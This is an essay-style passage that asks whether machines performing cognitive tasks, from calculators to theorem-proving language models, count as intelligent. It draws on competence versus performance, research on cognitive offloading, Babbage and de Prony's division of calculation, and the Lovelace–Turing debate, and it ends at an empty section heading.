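# Does Doing a Cognitive Task Make a Machine Intelligent? Offloading, Performance and the Criteria for Intelligence

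## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A cognitive task is a task that people do by thinking, such as adding up a bill, planning a route, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People have long handed such tasks to machines. The most familiar of these machines is the pocket calculator, which does sums better than any human, but almost nobody calls it intelligent. By 2026 people were also handing over research mathematics. A computer system that proves a new theorem strikes many observers as intelligent in a way that a calculator is not. Others regard it as a more powerful calculator and attribute the intelligence to the people who built the system, wrote its training texts and put the questions to it.

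Both reactions need a reason. If doing a cognitive task well were enough for intelligence, the calculator would qualify. But no achievement could ever count in a machine's favour if running computations were enough to disqualify it. The question is therefore what the theorem-proving system has, if anything, that the calculator lacks.

The word "intelligent" is little help by itself. In *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) points out that on a loose enough definition even a flywheel is intelligent, since it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy to keep a machine turning smoothly. A strict enough definition excludes the classic AI programs of the 1960s to 1980s, because they followed simple, rigid if-then rules. Schwitzgebel settles for a vague, middling sense that includes the standard examples of AI. This is good enough for sorting familiar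 systems but less useful when people disagree about a new one, because their disagreement is then about which of the old examples it resembles.

### Three claims about a machine

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims. The weakest, the task claim, is that the system did the task, so the sum is right or the proof holds. The stronger capacity claim is that the system has a lasting ability to do tasks of that kind, including ones it has not encountered before. The intelligence claim is that the system is intelligent.

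People who test AI systems already separate tasks from capacities. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the task (a mapping from inputs to outputs) from the capability that testers want to learn about, such as legal or mathematical reasoning. They also ask testers to specify the system, including its version, settings and any tools it can use. A score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, directly supports only a claim about how well the system did those tasks. How far it supports a claim about the system's capacity depends on which tasks the testers chose and how the system got its answers.

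Inferring intelligence from capacity is harder. The calculator has a lasting and very reliable capacity for arithmetic, so whatever it lacks must be something else. Aalto University's course text *Defining artificial intelligence* gives a similar example of a tic-tac-toe program that plays good moves by following fixed instructions, with no flexibility, learning or understanding. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) observe that an organism with simple goals in a stable environment can thrive on simple strategies, as nematode worms and shellfish do, and they call this the "Resilient Idiot" approach. But they don't want to rule out intelligence in every system that copes easily. A "Resilient Expert" also meets few problems it cannot handle, because it has rich stores of knowledge and several redundant ways of solving each problem, all of which took great resources to acquire. A system can therefore perform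 a task easily whether or not it is intelligent.

Consciousness and moral status are separate questions from intelligence. A being is conscious if it has experiences, and it has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. A theorem-proving system may feel nothing, while a mouse may well feel pain. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, argue that researchers can evaluate what artificial systems do without settling whether any of them is conscious, a matter on which the main theories disagree. They propose grading "awareness", meaning the ability to process, store and use information in goal-directed action. Their precedent is aviation, where "situation awareness" describes how a crew shares and uses information without implying that the crew has a collective mind. Intelligence can likewise be evaluated without settling whether a system is conscious, and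 the dispute over calculators and theorem provers concerns only intelligence.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have a standard distinction for judging when the task claim supports the capacity claim, between competence and performance. Noam Chomsky introduced it in 1965 for the study of language, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what the system does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do, which he treats as a separate question from whether they are intelligent.

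Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This restates the distinction without the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for humans.

Infants provide a clear case of failure despite competence. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that unsupported objects fall. To test this knowledge without requiring control of the hands, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it violated an expectation. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity but that other limitations, such as poor motor control, had hidden this knowledge.

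The same thing happens in language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated passes before it answers. In one test item, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model must fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Nobody had retrained it in between, so the early error was poor evidence that it lacked the ability.

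In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give a deliberately trivial example of success without competence. A user instructs a language model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right answer but no evidence that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin build a definition around cases like this. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". More precisely, there must be some background conditions (the wording of the prompt, the way the software selects outputs) under which the following holds reliably across many questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the output succeeds. The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that a model has a will.

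They also propose a test for whether an output is directed at a task: it should change when someone alters a relevant part of the input and stay the same when someone alters an irrelevant part. If someone replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will switch to 58, while the model instructed to output 57 will not. If someone replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", a model that is adding will keep its answer, while one picking random numbers between 50 and 60 probably won't.

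Under this definition, a competent model can still fail, because it needs only some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. The definition also excludes lucky or memorised successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who can sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because he has already seen all of these vases with their labels. He would be useful to an auctioneer who handled only those vases, but he would still lack the general ability to detect forgeries. Likewise, a machine's usefulness does not prove its competence.

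Harding and Sharadin concede that such a test is purely behavioural, so it cannot separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. They suspect that "genuine" understanding and mere sensitivity to patterns of words may be such a pair. Researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The test also does not resolve the original puzzle, because a calculator passes it. When the user changes 23 to 24, the display changes to 58, so the calculator is already competent at the task.

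A machine that performs a cognitive task well may still lack breadth. According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that when a person performs one sophisticated task, we credit them with general competence because they can probably perform many others. We cannot safely infer the same about a machine, which may lack even closely related abilities. Brooks's warning leaves open whether any machine has general competence, but it does mean that testers have to check for it ability by ability.

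### Language models and agents

The systems that now prove theorems are mostly built around large language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Harding and Sharadin describe the core of such a model as a single mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, typically with a formula called softmax: if token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Raising *T*, the "temperature", makes the choice of token more random. The software picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again, producing a letter or a proof one token at a time.

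Developers train the function instead of writing it by hand. They start with a network whose parameters, often billions of numbers, are more or less random. They run it on a vast quantity of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Further training gets the model to follow instructions. "Reasoning models" go through an additional stage, which Millière and Rathkopf say typically combines training on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and here it is applied to formal problems where a program can check the answer. The resulting model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and allowing it more steps can let it solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

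A model needs more software to act on anything. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, tracks the state of the task and loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person directing each step.

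This makes it less clear what the capacity claim is about. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and accept that very complex scaffolding may amount to a new model. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that a larger system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Whether "the AI" can play Hanabi therefore depends on whether the term refers to the bare model or the larger system.

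As of December 2026, the strongest agents prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and they write and repair software in jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. Current language models can also pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in typed conversation, and van Duijn and colleagues report that the leading models match people on many tests of reasoning about what others believe. According to the same textbook, much of this behaviour is brittle. Small changes to a test can cause a model to make mistakes, and a model's statements in text are sometimes inconsistent with its actions as an agent. These systems clearly satisfy the task claim over an enormous range of tasks, but the capacity claim needs checking case by case.

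### The Dartmouth conjecture

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made a much broader claim about machines and intelligence when they introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It does not follow that a machine that simulates intelligence has it, and they did not argue that it does.

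The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the Dartmouth proposers never defended their conjecture. She argues that calling it a conjecture let them avoid supporting it or defining its terms, and that they then went on as though learning and intelligence were known to be computable. She also regards the term "artificial intelligence" as marketing, a label that covered an assortment of research problems, would appeal to a funder, and set the project apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

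Bender is right about the text of the proposal. It lists seven topics, from programming a computer to use language to the role of randomness in creative thought, but it contains no definition of intelligence and no argument for the conjecture. A defender can reply that research programmes often start from an assumption and find support for it later, through results. That seems partly fair, but without a definition it is hard to say when anyone has succeeded in simulating a feature of intelligence. The conjecture gave researchers a reason to try, but it gives no independent support to the claim that a particular machine is intelligent.

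Language models fit the conjecture awkwardly. McCarthy and colleagues thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Developers of language models got around this obstacle by training a network, so no one had to describe precisely what translating or proving involves. One could argue that the trained parameters are such a description, but nobody can yet read them in full, and the conjecture seemed to promise a description that people could read.

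Bender also complains that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Separate, purpose-built systems predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and match faces, and the common label creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This warning is sound, but it applies less well to large language models, which Harding and Sharadin say are general-purpose by consensus, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and attempt a proof.

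McCarthy and colleagues also noted in their 1955 proposal that if a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid, one way to solve the problem is to try all possible answers in order. This applies to theorem proving, because a machine can check a formal proof. A program that generated every string of symbols in turn, and stopped when one passed a proof checker, would eventually prove any provable theorem, but it would have no better claim to intelligence than a calculator. McCarthy and colleagues set the method aside as inefficient and wanted a theory that would measure efficiency. A finished proof therefore does not by itself distinguish the theorem-proving system from the calculator. Any difference must lie in how the system arrived at the proof and how much blind search it avoided.

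## What happens when a cognitive task is handed to a machine

A task handed to a machine involves several steps, and the machine rarely does all of them. Someone chooses a goal, specifies an operation that will serve it and supplies the inputs. The machine executes the operation, and then someone checks the result and uses it. People who say that "the machine did the task" may mean that it only executed the operation or that it did nearly every step.

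### Adding 25 and 49

A shopper with 80 euros wants to buy two things that cost 25 and 49 euros. Adding the prices mentally, the shopper adds 5 and 9 to get 14, keeps the 4, carries the 1, and adds it to 2 and 4 to get 7, for a total of 74. The shopper then checks the result against 25 plus 50, which is 75, so 74 looks right and 80 euros is enough.

An abacus stores the running total in beads, with one rod for each column of digits. To add 49 to 25, a shopper sets the tens rod to 2 and the ones rod to 5, then raises the tens rod by 4, to 6. The ones rod has no room for 9 more, so the shopper adds ten and takes away one, which moves the tens rod up to 7 and the ones rod down to 4. The shopper still has to know every move. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) remarks that an abacus is only a decoration for someone who has forgotten how to move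 the beads.

With a calculator, the shopper presses the keys for 25, plus, 49 and equals. The circuits do the adding, including the carrying, using a procedure that engineers built into them.

| Step | In the head | With an abacus | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | Shopper | Shopper | Shopper |
| Specify the operation | Shopper | Shopper | Shopper, with the plus key |
| Supply the inputs | Shopper | Shopper, by setting beads | Shopper, by pressing keys |
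| Execute the operation | Shopper | Shopper moves the beads; the beads store the total | Circuits, by the engineers' procedure |
| Check and use the result | Shopper | Shopper | Shopper |

When a person hands a cognitive task to a machine, the machine takes over only the execution. As Guest puts it, a calculator's user still has to know which numbers to add, which function to apply and how to work the machine. Checking the result also depends on what the user knows. An adult adding 49 and 25 who types 94 instead of 49 will see 119 and suspect a slip, while a child who has never learned to add has no reason to doubt the answer.

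A shopper could instead photograph the price tags and ask a chatbot whether 80 euros will do. The model then has to extract the prices, decide to add them and do the sum, while the shopper contributes little more than the goal. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) contrasts search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can also take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. An agent that tests its own output also takes over part of the checking.

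### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists study the handing of cognitive tasks to machines from the user's side. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as using physical action to change a task's information-processing requirements so that it demands less of the mind. Its examples are setting a phone reminder for an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

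Although the word "offloading" suggests that work moves from a person to something else, the definition requires only that the person does less mental work. Some of that work may disappear. For example, someone who tilts their head to look at a tilted picture no longer has to rotate it in imagination, and nothing else does the imagining for them.

People offload more when a task would otherwise demand a lot of them, according to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* (2016), which reprints the main points of Risko and Gilbert's review. They also decide whether to offload based on how good they think their abilities are, and because they can misjudge them, they may offload too much or too little.

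The effects on the person are mixed. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* (2016) describes an experiment in which people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half of them expected the computer to save the file, and half expected it to erase the file. Those who expected it to be erased did better on a later memory test. Other studies found that people who store information externally remember less of it but are better at remembering where to find it. Skills such as flying a plane by hand or navigating a new place tend to deteriorate when people rely on automated aids. But no study at the time had found that phones shrink the capacity of short-term memory, and Risko expected a net benefit when people spend the freed effort on something productive.

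### Guest's definition of AI

Guest shifts the focus from the user to the relationship between user and artefact, and defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to take over some cognitive labour, however little. The word "appears" is deliberate, because Guest argues that the cognitive work in such systems comes from people, many of them out of sight, and that calling the machine intelligent hides them.

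The definition works in two steps. The first is to ask whether the artefact stands in any relationship to human cognitive labour. For the calculator the answer is yes, because without it the user would have to do the arithmetic, and arithmetic is cognitive labour. The second is to ask what the relationship does to human cognition, and here Guest distinguishes three types, which can overlap:

- **Replacement** is neutral. The artefact does the job, and people's abilities typically stay as they were.
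- **Enhancement** is beneficial. People typically gain a skill, and they can see what they put into the device.
- **Displacement** is harmful. People typically lose a skill or never acquire it, what goes into the system is opaque, nobody has specified exactly what should come out, and the system conceals a great deal of other people's labour.

Guest then applies the scheme to nine pairs, each of which sets an artefact beside the human work or ability it relates to.

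| Artefact | Human counterpart | Type | Effect on skill | Hidden labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Mental arithmetic | Enhancement | New skill | None |
| Calculator | Adult who can already add | Replacement | Unaffected | Moderate |
| Digital computer | Human computer | Displacement | Loss | High |
| Alarm clock | Knocker-upper | Replacement | New skill | Minimal |
| Camera | Vision | Enhancement | Unaffected | Moderate |
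| Garment factory | Tailor or seamstress | Displacement | Loss | Maximal |
| Large language model | Essay writing | Displacement | Loss | Maximal |
| Image generator | Artist | Displacement | Loss | Maximal |
| Chatbot | Companionship | Displacement | Loss | Maximal |

A human computer was a person who did calculations for a living, and in the twentieth century many were women. Katherine Johnson, for example, worked out spacecraft trajectories at NASA. Guest quotes her recollection that when NASA switched to electronic computers, her colleagues asked her to check the machine's trajectory, and she found it correct. Knocker-uppers did the job alarm clocks do now. Mary Smith, photographed in 1931, woke dockers in Limehouse, London, with a peashooter.

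The types fit the cases loosely. The alarm clock counts as a replacement although its users gained a skill, and the camera counts as an enhancement although vision stays as it was. The calculator can fall under any of the three types. Guest's table lists it as a replacement, but Guest writes that an adult's ordinary use of it is probably enhancement, since it saves time and erodes almost no existing skill (long division may fade, "but we tolerate this"). For a child who has not yet learned to add, it is mostly displacement. This child is stuck once a sum exceeds the largest number the display can show, whereas someone who knows addition can split the sum into parts or continue on paper. This variation fits the table poorly but agrees with the definition, which classifies relationships and so allows one device to fall under several types.

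By this definition, an alarm clock counts as AI. Guest accepts this and also wants to count astrolabes, sextants and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for modelling the heavens. Such a broad definition has advantages. A chess program remains AI after the public stops being impressed by it, so the term no longer depends on fashion or advertising. Old, well-understood devices can be used for comparison. Anyone applying the scheme also has to ask who else is doing the work, from the programmer to the badly paid worker who corrects a chatbot's output.

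The drawback of this scheme is that "AI" no longer distinguishes between the devices that people disagree about. An alarm clock, a calculator and a theorem prover all pass the first step, and the second step sorts them by their effects on people. Neither step tests whether a machine can cope with a problem that nobody prepared it for. Guest would not count this as a loss, because the paper rejects testing machines in isolation as a way to understand them. But the scheme still does not explain what the theorem prover has that the calculator lacks.

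Guest's verdict on language models is harsher than the scheme can support. Guest argues that a chatbot user contributes only a prompt, learns nothing substantial, and can never be sure that the output is what they wanted. This fairly describes a student who submits a generated essay, and it closely matches the child with the calculator. But a doctor who has written thousands of referral letters and corrects a chatbot's draft of the next one looks more like the adult with the calculator, and under Guest's own method the type depends on the use.

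Other papers classify offloading by how people use the tool. *Outsourcing cognition* (2025) distinguishes assistive offloading, such as using a reminder app, substitutive offloading, where the tool replaces some of the thinking, and disruptive offloading, which makes the user passive. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (2026) distinguishes habitual offloading from episodic offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates one operation and stays aware of having done so. It describes offloading as a behaviour rather than an impairment, and treats a lasting loss of unaided ability as a possibility still to be tested.

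Guest could answer that some marks of displacement remain however carefully the doctor works, since the doctor cannot see the people who wrote the training texts and labelled the data, often for little or no pay. This charge is true and serious, but it concerns how companies made the system, while loss of skill concerns the person using it. "Displacement" covers both, so evidence for the first can look like evidence for the second. Some output can also be verified, since a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid. Guest's verdict is plausible for the three pairs in the table, at least where the user hands over the whole activity, but it does not extend to every use of a chatbot.

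### Logarithms made like pins

Long before electronic computers replaced human ones, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided calculation into pieces so small that most of the people doing it needed no mathematics. In the 1790s, the revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with the decimal metric system. Astronomers and surveyors needed printed logarithm tables because logarithms let them multiply large numbers by adding. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* (1824), de Prony recalls that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the job by existing methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the passage on the division of labour in a pin factory, and decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

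De Prony set up three groups. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew analysis well turned the formulas into starting numbers and wrote these on the top line of large hundred-line sheets. Seventy or eighty workers filled in the other ninety-nine lines, though surviving salary lists suggest there were far fewer, perhaps twenty or so at any one time. They had to write legibly and know how to add and subtract, and each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day. Everything was calculated twice as a check. De Prony estimated that at most one per cent of the roughly 2.3 million numbers in the finished tables came from the formulas, and the rest came from adding and subtracting.

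The technique that made this possible is the method of differences. The English mathematician Charles Babbage explains it in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) with a table of squares:

- The squares run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25.
- The gaps between them (the first differences) are 3, 5, 7, 9.
- The gaps between those gaps (the second differences) are always 2.

The gap between consecutive squares is (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, which grows by 2 each time *n* grows by 1. A worker who has reached 25, with 9 as the latest gap, adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. The worker doesn't have to multiply 6 by 6 or even know what a square is. For logarithms, no row of differences is exactly constant, but after several rounds of subtraction the differences change so little over a short stretch that a worker can treat them as constant. The algebraists therefore had to supply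 new starting values at regular intervals.

Babbage saw that a machine could do the workers' part. He asks the reader to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, each of which strikes the number its hand points to when someone pulls its string. Each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one. A starts at 1, B at 3 and C at 2, and someone pulls the strings in the order A, B, C, over and over. In the first round, A strikes 1, B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, and C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. In the following rounds, A strikes 4, 9, 16 and so on through the squares.

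In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage calculated how much labour a full-sized "engine" of this kind would have saved de Prony. The algebraists would have given their numbers to the machine instead of to the workers, and the number of people calculating would have fallen from ninety-six to twelve. The twelve would still have chosen formulas and prepared starting values, and superintendents would have looked after the machine and collected the results. Babbage proposed to mechanise the execution and leave most of the specifying to people.

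Babbage also argued that dividing mental work, like dividing the making of needles, lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step needs, so that no accomplished mathematician is paid to do simple sums. *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* describes the workers' share as labour that "may almost be termed mechanical", and reports that nine-tenths of them knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, yet were usually more accurate than those who knew more. De Prony had similarly said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from people of "the most limited intelligence". Neither gives figures for accuracy. De Prony also mentions that many of his workers had come to the workshop for safety during the Revolution and were from very different backgrounds, so a lack of mathematical training may be all that many of them had in common.

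### How calculation lost its standing

In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017) describes how calculation fell in status from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one between about 1800 and 1970, although people remained deeply involved in it throughout. Her account complicates the conclusion, suggested by Babbage's reasoning, that arithmetic never needed intelligence.

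People began to see calculation as mechanical before there were any useful machines to do it. De Prony's workers had only quill pens, yet he called their operations purely mechanical. Babbage's engine stayed largely unbuilt for over a century, and reliable calculating machines came into wide use only from the 1870s. Daston argues that people then concluded that calculation was mindless and came to see those who were good at it as machine-like, while hardly anyone concluded that the machines were intelligent.

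Calculating prodigies show the change most clearly. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers told stories of the young Euler, Gauss and Ampère doing sums in their heads, and treated this as an early sign of genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, calculating prodigies were performing in vaudeville. The psychologist Alfred Binet tested two of them in the 1890s and set one against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers, but the prodigy won on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that the prodigies were exceptional in their memory and power of attention.

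Working with machines still took mental effort. At the British Nautical Almanac office, which published astronomical tables for navigation, a supervisor could once tell one employee to "Do the Moon Transit" and collect the finished calculation four or five months later. After the office bought calculating machines around 1930, six or seven people shared that job and needed 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The operators, mostly women, had to concentrate without a break. The head of accounting at a French railway company thought nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or for more than fourteen days in a row each month. Employers recovered the cost of the machines mainly by hiring cheaper staff.

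Daston therefore focuses on the algebraists, who broke difficult problems into steps simple enough for a person or machine to follow without understanding the problem. She calls this "analytical intelligence" and traces it through the supervisors of calculating offices to computer programming. Before mechanisation, the same person planned and carried out the Moon transit calculation. Afterwards, planning was a separate job, and carrying out the calculation looked as if it had never required thought.

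Calculation may have lost its prestige partly because of what people discovered about arithmetic and partly because of how they judged those who did it. The method of differences shows that a worker can produce a correct table of squares without knowing what a square is. But Daston points out in an interview with Phenomenal World that employers also divided calculation as finely as they could in order to hire the cheapest labour available, at first schoolboys and later highly educated women, whom the observatories paid half of what men earned. Work done by poorly paid people easily gets a reputation for being simple. Yet the human computers' work still took unrelenting attention, which psychologists around 1900 regarded as the highest expression of consciousness. The history therefore shows that calculation lost its prestige and can be done without understanding, but not that people used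 no intelligence when they did it.

### Replacing thought with something that does not think

Babbage's engine followed the same steps as the workers it was meant to replace, but *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) collects cases in which the machine does nothing resembling what the person did. Someone toasting bread over a fire has to watch it, judge how brown it is and adjust its distance from the heat. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right length of time. People clean an oven by identifying different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove each one, while a self-cleaning oven does it by getting very hot. Carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but anyone can make one by pouring chocolate into a mould, and Grace doubts that anybody would call the mould artificial intelligence.

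Pouring orange juice shows how such devices work without thought. A person has to recognise the glass, judge where it is and watch the level. A juice machine has a button that a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions, all of which let it catch the juice. The designer has arranged the surroundings so that the machine never has to work out where the glass is. Much as with the tilted head, this eliminates some of the cognitive work instead of moving it into the device.

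Grace gives an economic reason for this pattern. People often use thought because they have plenty of it and other things are scarce. One could make toast without any judgment by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that came out best, but that would waste bread. Human intelligence is flexible, so it is already on hand for whatever comes up, while a special tool costs a lot to devise and make. When the same problem keeps returning, the tool becomes worth making, and it frees human intelligence for other things.

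Guest's definition and Grace's usage conflict over these cases. Judging when bread is done is cognitive labour, so a toaster passes Guest's first step and the relationship counts as AI. Grace would say that intelligence went into making the toaster but that the toaster has none. But both look for the intelligence in the people behind the device, and neither thinks a machine needs a mind to automate a mental task.

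The calculator is a less extreme case than the mould. It follows a procedure for carrying that people also use, and it can do sums its designers never saw, but nothing other than sums. Grace's argument applies best to tasks that recur in much the same form and, as she says herself, to a period before computers could act very much like brains. A language model does not fit the contrast between flexible thought and fixed tools well. Its developers put in a large effort in advance, as the maker of a mould does, but its users then bring it letters, programs and proofs that nobody had in mind during development. A theorem needs proving only once, and nobody would build a special device to prove it, because anyone who knew how to design the device would already have the proof.

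## Whether offloading argues for or against the machine's intelligence

An offloading argument starts from the fact that a machine has taken over a cognitive task and ends with a conclusion about the machine's intelligence. People argue this way for opposite conclusions. Applied to a theorem prover, the argument for the machine's intelligence runs as follows:

1. Proving a new theorem requires intelligence.
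2. The machine has proved a new theorem.
3. So the machine has intelligence.

The argument against starts from the same fact:

1. People can hand a task to a machine only once they have made it mechanical or supplied examples of how to do it.
2. The intelligence that the task needs belongs to whoever made it mechanical or supplied the examples.
3. So the intelligence belongs to those people, and the machine has none of its own.

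### What "requires" means

The weak point of the argument for the machine's intelligence is the word "requires". It could mean that people need intelligence to prove a new theorem, or that anything would. If the premise is only about people, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine may have found the proof in some other way. If the premise is about anything that could prove the theorem, the conclusion follows, but nobody has shown that the premise is true, and anyone who doubts the machine's intelligence will doubt the premise too. The argument sounds convincing because it is easy to accept the premise about people and then apply it to everything.

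Grace's toaster shows that a machine can replace human judgment without exercising any. Chess is a harder case, because people long regarded it as a mark of high intellect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, many thought this settled whether machines could be intelligent. Halpern replies in *No Ghost in the Machine* that chess tests people's concentration, memory and ability to sit still for hours, none of which is difficult for a computer. Strong human players also recognise positions that resemble ones they have seen before, whereas Deep Blue analysed each position from scratch and relied on speed. Halpern concludes that the computer does not play chess at all. This is hard to accept, since it makes legal moves and wins, but he needs only the weaker claim that two players can win using quite different abilities.

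A defender of the argument can adopt the narrower premise that some tasks are too hard for any unintelligent method to finish in the time available. This may well be true of proving some theorems. But it is a claim about methods, so supporting it requires evidence of how the machine found its proof, and the fact that people handed over the task doesn't provide that evidence.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

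The argument against the machine's intelligence is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's design for a general-purpose machine that would follow instructions on punched cards. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its role, in her view, was to help people use what they already knew. In the same passage, she warned that people tend to overrate a new invention at first and then, once disappointed, to undervalue it.

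Halpern, who quotes the passage in full, thinks nobody has improved on it. He reads it as claiming both that a computer can do only what people know how to instruct it to do and that it can do all of that. The second claim explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking. For Halpern, a program is human thought that someone has "canned" for a machine to execute. He suspects that people who credit the computer with the thought are assuming that a good thing must originate wherever they usually find it. By that reasoning, he says, there would have to be an orchestra inside a CD player.

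Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He responded to the charge that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted in them by teaching. He also rejected the charge that machines can never take us by surprise, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had not bothered to work out what they would do. He thought this charge rested on the mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A person can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will output.

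Halpern accuses Turing of making too much of Lovelace's omission of the word "only", when Turing knew perfectly well that she meant it. Even if Halpern is right about what Lovelace meant, that doesn't settle whether she was correct. Halpern's argument about surprise is stronger. An audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant vanish, but it would also be surprised if the curtain opened and the elephant were still there. Its surprise shows what it expected and very little about the elephant. Turing had anticipated a similar objection, that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and did the machine no credit. His question about teaching is the better half of his reply, because it challenges the assumption that an ability belongs to whoever it came from.

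### From instructions to examples

Lovelace's wording fits language models badly. Nobody knows how to order a machine, step by step, to translate a letter, and the developers of language models didn't need to know, because they supplied enormous numbers of examples instead. Recent versions of the argument therefore put more weight on the examples and the people who produced them.

The most developed version is by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025). *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, argues that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. It compares them with writing, print, internet search, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have accumulated. A language model condenses a vast body of text into something a stranger can question, much as a market price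 condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number that a stranger can act on. On this view, the model is like a library, and asking whether it is intelligent is misplaced.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully towards a goal from the need to be intelligent. If he is right, a machine's success at an offloaded task does not show that it is intelligent. His claim gives less support to the argument against the machine's intelligence, because it does not show that a particular machine has none, or that the missing intelligence must be in someone else.

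### A pupil and a recording

The argument against assumes that where an ability came from determines who has it now. Teaching is a counterexample. A teacher shows a pupil the steps of long division and works through some examples. When the pupil can divide numbers that never came up in class, the ability is the pupil's own. If the intelligence stayed with whoever supplied the steps and examples, no pupil would ever have any, and neither would the teacher, who learned division the same way.

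A defender will answer that a machine is not a pupil and may be more like a video of the lesson, which also comes entirely from the teacher but cannot divide anything. This comparison weakens the defender's argument, because the pupil and the video have the same origin. They differ in whether they can do a division that the teacher never demonstrated. To show that a language model resembles the video, a defender has to examine how it handles new problems or how it works inside. Guest's complaint about hidden labour is also about origins, so it does not settle the matter either.

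The comparison with the pupil is limited, however, because by the same reasoning a calculator's ability to divide is its own, and that does not make the calculator intelligent. Where an ability came from does not determine whether having it amounts to intelligence, since human intelligence came from natural selection, which is not intelligent.

### The person and the tool together

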